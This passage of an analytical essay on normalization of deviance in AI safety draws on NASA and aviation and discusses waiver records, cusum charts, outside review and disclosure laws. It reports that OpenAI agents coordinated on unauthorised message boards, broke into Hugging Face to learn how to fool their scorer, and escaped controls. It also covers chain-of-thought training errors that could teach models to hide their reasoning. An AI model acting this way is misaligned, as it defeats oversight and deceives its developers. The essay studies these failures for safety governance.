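Other decisions are evidence against normalization of deviance. On 5 July, staff opened a security incident as soon as they recognised a compromise, rather than dismissing it as typical of hacking tests. OpenAI also describes an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, that did unwanted things its tests had not caught. OpenAI's staff paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. They were watching the model closely and limiting its use, which made the behaviour easier to notice and a pause easier to order. The company chose to publish this example, so it may not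 be typical, but it shows that at least some staff still treated unwanted behaviour as a reason to stop.

On the evidence so far, poor security made the break-in possible, and warnings that failed to reach or persuade the right people allowed it to happen. The executives' emails point to production pressure from above as another factor. Normalization remains possible, and the ticket from 27 June and whatever staff wrote when they approved the restart could settle the question. If either cites earlier behaviour of the same kind as a reason to continue, the case for normalization becomes much stronger. It would also help to know how many alerts the on-call staff handled that month, because letting one test continue is easier to understand if they had hundreds of alerts than if they had three.

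OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default that apparently applied in June, when staff needed a reason to stop. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

This will probably cause many unnecessary pauses, but they may be worth it. Suppose only one severe alert in 20 is real, and each pause holds up a test for half a day. Catching one real danger would then delay testing by a total of ten days. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold five weeks later.

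The rule has the same weak point as NASA's classifications, because a person or program has to decide whether an alert is severe. If responders thought an alert came from ordinary hacking-test traffic, they might rate it lower, and the 30-minute limit would not apply. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. The new controls had not prevented the escape, but the company still did not treat escapes as routine.

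### An error that kept coming back

At Anthropic, a similar training error affected several models. Developers generally try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). If they did, the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hide its real reasons, which would make monitors that read the chain of thought less useful. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists the times Anthropic rewarded or punished chains of thought by mistake.

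The list includes a miscommunication about Claude Opus 4 and a technical error that affected a small number of training episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Anthropic disclosed the second error in the Opus 4.6 system card. It later reported a larger error that exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the program that assigns rewards. This error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

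AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that Anthropic also disclosed the 8 per cent figure in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had mattered, but acknowledged that it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways that people can't follow.

Anthropic seems to have kept its standard, because it still called each exposure an error, but it evidently did not change its process enough. When it published the system card for Opus 4.6, it had found the smaller error in that model's training but not the larger one. Any checks staff made after the first discovery were too narrow to find the larger error, which had the same effect. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point, at least to prevent this particular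 problem. NASA's response to the damage on flight 51-B, a stronger leak check for one joint, was similarly narrow.

Anthropic has not publicly identified who made the errors. They look like mistakes by technical staff who built or ran the training systems, and nothing suggests that a safety team approved them. The evidence therefore points to a repeated failure to fix a process, which is serious but not yet normalization of deviance. It would become that if staff began to treat a certain amount of exposure as acceptable, as NASA did with O-ring erosion. For instance, they might approve a model with 5 per cent exposure because Mythos had 8 per cent.

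## Records that would show standards slipping

If Anthropic's staff ever approved a model with 5 per cent exposure because Mythos had 8 per cent, outsiders could recognise that reasoning only if someone had written it down. Historians can follow the O-ring decisions because NASA's charts survive. A safety team that wants to notice its own standards slipping has to create such records deliberately and agree in advance how to interpret them.

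### Five things to write down

The team needs a dated copy of each requirement as first adopted, so that it can see the total change since then. The fictional company granted one waiver in March, one in June and none in September. The January checklist would have shown that the expert exercise had disappeared, but anyone who looked only at waivers would have thought the standard had recovered.

People can defeat this record by quietly replacing the copy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones. Zhu stored a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone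 alters a single character, and a safety team could do the same.

A waiver of a safety requirement should name the requirement, the facts about the model that justify the exception, the person who approved it and the date it expires. Waivers can expose normalization of deviance, because a reader can see when the only reason given is an earlier waiver. Staff who want fewer waivers on record can cover several departures with one waiver or call a departure a clarification. They can also renew old waivers without rereading them, so a renewal should require a new reason.

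A register can also grow until nobody understands it. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that Columbia left on its last flight with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger had. The whole programme had nearly 6,000. A two-year review after the accident cut these to about 500 by removing duplicates and entries for parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew. A single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers, and most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been in place since NASA cleared out the register after Challenger. Expiry dates would have removed many of the outdated entries, though a shorter register doesn't by itself mean a safer shuttle.

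It also matters who can grant a waiver. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which managers may not change a requirement unless both the organisation that owns it and the one that checks compliance approve.

The nearest public equivalent at an AI company is the list of four shortfalls that Anthropic published in October 2024. It gives a reason for each but no names or expiry dates, and Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That may be true, but giving every entry the same rating doesn't help readers find the serious ones. Anthropic similarly concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better.

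A record of test coverage for each risk would show whether production pressure was causing staff to skip tests. Staff could game it by running a weak version of each test and marking it complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations, warns that developers may present a complete record as proof of good testing when it proves only good documentation. The coverage record should therefore also include the share of deliberately planted faults that were detected.

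The delay between a release and its system card would show whether late publication was becoming routine. A company could keep the delay at zero by publishing a card with little detail on time, or by changing a model without announcing a release. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the name a customer uses for a model doesn't always refer to the same model. Google says openly that its auto-updated Gemini names always lead to the latest stable version, and Anthropic is also open about the fact that the models behind its convenience names change over time. If the delay is measured only from announced launches, an unannounced change never counts as late, so it should be measured from any change to the model behind a public name.

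The team should record what happened in each near miss, what harm was possible, who decided to continue or stop, and why. These records would show which warnings staff had begun to treat as routine and which never reached anyone with the power to act. They are also the easiest records to manipulate, since people can rate an event as minor or fail to report it, so a fall in near misses could mean better safety or worse reporting. Tracking how often near misses led the team to stop work is more informative. If eight of ten near misses led to a pause last year and two of ten equally serious ones did this year, the team has probably become more tolerant.

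### Adding up small increases

Even with good records, a reviewer who compares each release only with the last could miss a slow rise in the counts. Factories and hospitals use a cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, to detect such rises. The chart adds up how far each count exceeds a fixed target, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation. If the running sum would fall below zero, it restarts at zero.

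Suppose a team expects one waiver per release and sets the allowance at 0.5. After each release, the team adds the number of waivers to a running sum and subtracts 1.5. It investigates when the sum reaches 4.

| Release | Waivers | Waivers minus 1.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.5 | 4 |

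Because the target is fixed, the alarm sounds at the sixth release even though the number of waivers never rose by more than one from one release to the next. If the team had used the previous release's count as the target each time, the sum would never have passed 0.5. If the team had raised the target to 2 after the fourth release, the sum would have reached only 2 by the sixth, and the alarm would not have sounded. Anyone who changes the target should have to record the change and the reason.

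The allowance is usually half the increase the team wants to catch, according to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a team that wants to catch an increase of one waiver per release. The limit balances false alarms against slow detection. The next table assumes that waivers occur independently and at random, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts.

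| Alarm set at | Average releases until a false alarm, if the true rate stays at 1 | Average releases until the alarm, if the true rate is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 122 | 7.5 |

A company with twelve releases a year would have a false alarm about every two years with the lower limit and every ten years with the higher one. The lower limit seems better for a safety team, because an unnecessary review every two years does little harm compared with several more releases under a weakened standard. But if false alarms are frequent, staff may learn to dismiss them.

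A team should use both a cusum and a simple chart that judges each point separately, because the cusum detects small shifts much sooner and the simple chart detects large jumps slightly sooner. In the textbook's comparison for normally distributed measurements, when the average shifts by one standard deviation, the simple chart takes about 44 observations to detect the change and the cusum takes about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple chart takes 2 and the cusum 2.6.

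Alarm limits set by formula can be more lenient towards larger organisations. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* sets each hospital's limit by simulation, to give a chosen probability of a false alarm. On one measure, a large hospital where a third of recorded cases were adverse events raised no alarm, while a smaller one with 29 per cent did. This was partly because hospitals with more patients got wider limits. An AI company that set its limits this way could likewise get wider ones just by releasing more models.

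An alarm is only a reason to investigate. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to a year of hospital births and found 27 babies in poor condition soon after birth, ten more than expected. It nevertheless advises investigators to check the data before they blame anyone, because a signal doesn't necessarily mean that care got worse. Similarly, waivers might rise because a company adopted stricter requirements, or because a new manager began recording exceptions that colleagues used to make informally. The chart also counts a skipped biology test and a late form equally, so the team should keep a separate chart for serious waivers.

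### Telling learning from normalization

Outsiders can read companies' safety frameworks, though not their waiver registers. Barkett and colleagues propose using the history of these frameworks to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. In their September 2026 paper, they compare the Challenger launch with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find the same four mechanisms in the run-up to each.

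Three of these are familiar from NASA: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, and structural secrecy. The fourth, the erosion of independent oversight, is clearest in the case of the 737 MAX. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

A company's records could show signs of the first three mechanisms. Production pressure would show in coverage, false assurance in the reasons given for waivers, and structural secrecy in the path each near-miss report took. Weak oversight is harder to detect from records, because a company that nobody checks also controls what goes into them.

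Barkett and colleagues argue that all four occur in AI development, but admit that "consistency is not proof", since their evidence would also fit organisations that were learning. They offer a partial test based on timing. Revisions should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a surprising test result, if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if they are normalizing deviance.

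They also expect language to become more permissive under normalization, and thresholds to become clearer or stronger under learning. This is a less useful sign than timing, because learning sometimes gives people good reason to loosen a rule, as Anthropic did with its sixfold margin.

For a fair test, the coders who judge the revisions would have to not know which answer would support which theory. Researchers could split each framework into commitments and pair the old and new wording of each one. They would then remove dates, company names and telltale terms such as "ASL-3", and show each pair in random order. The coders would say only which wording was stricter, without knowing which came later. Other researchers would list safety and competitive events, with their dates, before seeing any of the coders' judgments. If language models did the coding, removing the names might not be enough,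 since the original frameworks may be in their training data.

Even with blind coding, revisions can follow a rival's launch by chance. Suppose rivals launch important models at random, on average once every 30 days, and researchers count a revision as competitive if a launch occurred in the previous 60 days. The chance of at least one launch in any 60-day period is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent, so about ten of twelve revisions unrelated to competition would still count as competitive. Researchers would have to compare the result with randomly chosen dates, and twelve revisions are too few to detect anything but a very strong pattern.

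When a rival releases a powerful model, it adds to the pressure to keep up and provides new information about what models can do, so a revision that follows could be a response to either. The date of a revision may also mislead, because staff may argue for a change long before it appears, as Karnofsky did with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

Dated internal proposals would be better evidence of why a company changed a standard than its public explanation, which staff write after the decision. If a rival's launch prompted the change and a disappointing test result happened to support it, the company could mention only the test in its announcement. The proposals would show which reason came first.

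A clear link to competition wouldn't establish normalization of deviance, because company leaders might openly lower a standard in response to a rival, knowing what they were giving up. The test can help separate learning from competitive pressure. But to tell whether a change was normalization or a deliberate choice, researchers would also need to know whether the people involved still recognised the old standard as the standard.

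### What researchers have found by coding revisions

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria and noted what changed when two of them revised their frameworks during the study. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and wrote instead that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The study observes that when a company publishes no explanation, outsiders can hardly tell whether such a change is a considered decision or a retreat.

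Zhu has done the most systematic work so far, tracing commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, and whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision. The last column of the table shows the share of changes that the companies' accounts omitted or mentioned only vaguely.

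| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

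Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, which is strong evidence of norm drift in the written promises. But that share leaves out new commitments. If these count as improvements, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. Zhu also classed any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, though the share is still 70 per cent without those cases. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so Microsoft's move from discussing possible improvements every six months to every twelve counted as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

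Some of the losses make later drift harder to detect. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly by the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it replaced this with progress faster than "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In April 2025 it made third-party testing discretionary, but did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log.

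Zhu also examined version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a small revision issued in April 2026 that was not among the twelve. Anthropic wrote that the revision's two clarifications did not significantly change the substance. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. All five appeared in the marked-up copy Anthropic published, but its written summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

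Companies did not clearly announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that organisations tend to publicise the rules they add and say less about the ones they loosen, without necessarily intending to mislead. The gap was much smaller for changes the account omitted completely, at 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. So companies described weakenings more vaguely, but there is little sign that they omitted them more often.

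The coding needs an independent check. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, settled the disputed cases. In a later "blind" check, model coders could not see the earlier codes but did see the documents, so it was not blind in the way the timing test requires. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items and agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become stronger or weaker (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change (about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667). No human coded the material independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the most changes in the data.

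Zhu did not match the revisions to outside events, so the study measures the direction of change but not its cause. Readers also can't tell from a published framework whether safety staff, lawyers or executives wanted a change.

### Deciding before the results arrive

A team can make its records harder to reinterpret by writing down its expectations before a test. One way is the premortem that Barkett and colleagues recommend, in which staff imagine that a release has ended in disaster. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that premortems lowered people's confidence in a plan more than methods such as listing its pros and cons. This could help an overconfident team, but less confident people don't always make better decisions, and a related method did little for the pilots in Walmsley's thesis.

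Premortems are more useful when staff keep a record of the routes to disaster they imagined before each release, because a reviewer can later check which routes anyone tested. If staff copy the list unchanged from one release to the next even though the model has new abilities, that is a sign the exercise has become a formality.

Fixing the threshold first prevents people from deciding what counts as dangerous after they know the score. This matters because a company close to a launch usually hopes to find that its model is below the threshold. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) offers some evidence from medicine. It examined 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers had not publicly registered their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit.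 Afterwards, when they had, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years too, but the fall is large, and it suggests that people who can choose their measure late tend to find what they hoped for.

AI companies have sometimes used such rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required staff to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show its stronger safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed the release of a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The limit was lax, but anyone could see that and check whether a model met it. xAI has since replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk, which are harder to check.

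A preset threshold can also fail if testers can repeat the test. If a borderline model has a 40 per cent chance of passing each run, a team that runs the test three times and keeps the best result will pass it 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). The team therefore has to fix the number of runs along with the passing score, and record every run. It should also log each case in which reviewers overrule a preset score, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can. One well-explained override may be good judgment, but several in a row that favour release would suggest that the team no longer treats the threshold as binding.

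## Outside review, protected dissent and disclosure law

A log of overruled test scores helps only if its readers include someone who doesn't already think of overruling them as normal. The people who made the exceptions compare each new one with the last, so they have trouble noticing how far the standard has moved. An outsider can still compare each exception with the original rule.

To do this, the outsider needs access to the original records, enough technical knowledge to understand them, a job that doesn't depend on their conclusion, and the power to publish a finding or stop the work. Suppose a company's staff miss half of all dangerous changes, and a reviewer working from the raw records also misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of the dangerous changes get past both. But a reviewer who sees only the staff's summary will tend to miss whatever the staff missed,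 so nearly half could still get through.

### A second chain of command at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to take control of technical requirements away from managers who had launch dates to meet. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the requirements, decide on every waiver and receive funding directly from headquarters. NASA set one up under its chief engineer, who gave selected senior engineers personal authority over particular technical subjects. A shuttle manager who wanted to waive a requirement needed the agreement of the engineer responsible for it.

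In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded their opposition to launching flight STS-121. They wanted engineers to redesign some foam-covered ramps on the fuel tank first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station. The flight returned safely, which doesn't show that Griffin was right. But the objection had reached him, and everyone knew that he had overruled it and why. By contrast, the programme office in Houston never heard about the engineers' objections before Challenger's last launch.

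In February 2009, the doubters prevailed, and managers put off the next launch by about a month while engineers investigated a fuel-system valve that had cracked on the previous flight.

These two decisions are better evidence for the new system than the shuttle's later record. NASA lost two crews in the first 113 shuttle missions and none in the 22 after Columbia. Even if the risk per flight had stayed at 2 in 113, NASA would have had about a 68 per cent chance of completing those 22 missions safely.

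NASA also weakened the authority's independence within a few years by moving much of its power to engineering managers at the field centres. These managers knew the hardware well, but their centres also worked for the programmes whose requirements the managers were supposed to protect. The accident board had wanted to keep those two roles separate.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

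The FAA, the American aviation regulator, then started a programme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send alerts. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

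Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust the reporting system. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to estimate. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't show how common a hazard is.

Collecting warnings also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners came close near the airport, 85 of them very close. The FAA had the data but kept the helicopter route open.

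The nearest equivalent in AI is probably METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It pools warnings across companies, as aviation does. But the companies took part voluntarily, and employees still need a permanent channel for reporting near misses to someone who can't punish them.

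### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team originally had two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all, after the team raised questions about the data it had received.

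The extra visits gave the team much more evidence. It began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end it had about 1,300, including transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the main message board, and it had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

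The investigation also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and broke in mostly to learn how to fool the program that scored them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had reflected the common but mistaken belief that they broke in to steal the answers.

The team's independence was more limited than its access. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Reviewers who depend on invitations also have a reason to soften their findings, even if nobody asks them to.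 METR admitted worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected "judgment calls" about drafting and redaction.

The team couldn't run the model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. There were far more transcripts than the team could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

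The dispute over scope is about which dates and subjects the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer points out that this fell outside the investigation and that OpenAI has published little about it.

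In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to give outside investigators access, and it gave the team more data each time the team found a gap. METR had proposed much broader access for investigations of this kind, including running the models and searching their training data. But METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrow first inquiry was a reasonable way to get facts out quickly.

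A longer period alone would not have shown whether staff had come to accept bad behaviour, because all seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions or the test. None covered why people let the tests continue in June or restarted them in July. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were also out of scope.

According to one footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If those researchers already knew this in June, the behaviour may have become familiar to them before it caused any harm. But they told the team this after the break-in, and could have learned it while investigating. A follow-up inquiry could settle this by asking each of them when they first heard of the boards and what they did next.

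### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR examine its written arguments about risk. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible", but thought several parts of the argument were weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is a fair use of a deployment record when the model hasn't changed, but it means that even an outside reviewer relied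 partly on nothing having gone wrong yet.

A second review, by METR (2026), was harsher. It examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

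Separating the conclusion from the argument was valuable because a team that reaches the right answer by a weak argument may reuse that argument for a more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, so its criticism could have some effect before the next release.

But these reviews covered only what Anthropic had chosen to write about, and the second covered only the section on automated research. Anthropic later found that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, which a reviewer of that section had little reason to examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low.

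METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release a model. Since April 2026, the company's oversight trust has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one. Relying on one organisation so often also carries some risk. METR proposed safety frameworks, compares them and reviews companies' work under them, and over several years its staff could get used to the industry's habits. An occasional review by a team that has never worked with the company would help guard against this.

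### The Preparedness team

OpenAI also changed its internal reviewers at the end of July, when it divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. It described this as streamlining, according to TNW, and denies having disbanded the team. The company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Nobody appears to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

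As with NASA's move to its field centres, specialists who work beside the engineers may find it harder to object to their colleagues' plans. The risk is smaller if the subject leaders all report to OpenAI's head of safety and not to the managers of its products, as OpenAI says they do. It would be larger if those managers controlled the specialists' pay and promotion, but the published accounts don't cover this.

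TNW counts this as the third safety team OpenAI has disbanded, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Company leaders made these decisions, and announced reorganisations are not evidence that safety staff had lowered their standards. OpenAI could appoint someone to maintain the team's records, so that the reasons for old exceptions aren't lost, and let that person object to a release.

### Employees who object

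Insiders often know more than an outside reviewer can learn in six days. Anthropic has an internal policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting the people who report them. In February 2026, it expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

The informal route could be the most useful part for catching normalization of deviance. An employee who has seen three similar exceptions may feel uneasy without being sure anyone has broken a rule, and it is easier to ask a question than to accuse someone. However, the channel covers violations of the policy, so if Anthropic has already loosened a rule, an employee who thinks the new version is unsafe has no violation to report.

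Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs around the start of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company later said that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details.

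The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI gave one reason, and only verbally, which was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Balesni was told that speaking too much to outside safety groups had led to a loss of trust, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang was told the problem was access to an executive's email, but said the company had granted that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it.

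In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November.

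The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and it can't check what an employee sent in a message that no longer exists. But the researchers' account fits what the company told each of them, if they have reported it accurately, and OpenAI could respond with specifics without revealing secrets. In Wang's case, it could publish the rule and the date the access should have ended, and say whether the request to IT exists.

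Whatever the true reason, colleagues may conclude that close contact with outside reviewers is risky. That would weaken the next investigation, because METR's team depended on staff who were willing to talk. OpenAI said in a statement on X, reported by NPR, that it remains committed to outside evaluation and agrees with the researchers' recommendations. Employees would have more reason to believe this if someone outside the management line could see the evidence and rule on it. Aviation solved a similar problem by having people file reports with an agency that cannot punish them.

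### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws on the most capable AI models. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The table is current as of December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: code of practice |
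|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026 |
| Changes to a safety framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Broadly the same as California | Send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why; publish a summary where necessary |
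| Incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation against safety staff who use protected channels; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No special protection in the Act; general state labour law applies | Signatories should not retaliate against staff who inform the authorities; EU whistleblower law also covers breaches of the AI Act |

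The rule on framework changes addresses silent revisions by requiring a company to explain why it deletes an important limit from its framework. But the company initially decides whether a change is "material". Anthropic described its exclusion of more insiders as minor, and a company that sincerely thinks a change is minor might not explain it fully.

Incident reporting has the same weakness in a more serious form. Most of SB 53's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face may qualify, but the unapproved messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May are much less likely to. Staff who thought those messages unimportant would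 not have considered reporting them. The duty to report therefore depends on staff judging how serious an event is, and normalization distorts that judgement. A list of events that companies must always report, such as any escape from a test environment, would rely on that judgement less.

SB 53 protects employees mainly when they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. METR is not on the list of protected recipients. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, talking to METR would probably not count as a protected report, though a report to OpenAI's own managers might.

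None of these rules lets an outside reviewer stop a release. The European code comes closest to requiring review. Companies that sign it must use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. California only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

### Whether disclosure makes records worse

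Some safety staff worry, with some evidence, that this disclosure will add paperwork and reduce safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that some of Anthropic's old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". Anthropic's self-imposed three-month evaluation deadline had led to rushed tests. A government deadline would be harder to change if it turned out badly.

The law could also make frameworks vaguer. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we would consider pausing". Researchers could test for this by applying Zhu's method to revisions from before and after January 2026, and comparing companies the law covers with smaller ones it doesn't. They would have to allow for other causes, such as Karnofsky's push to rewrite Anthropic's policy, which began in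 about early 2025, before SB 53 became law.

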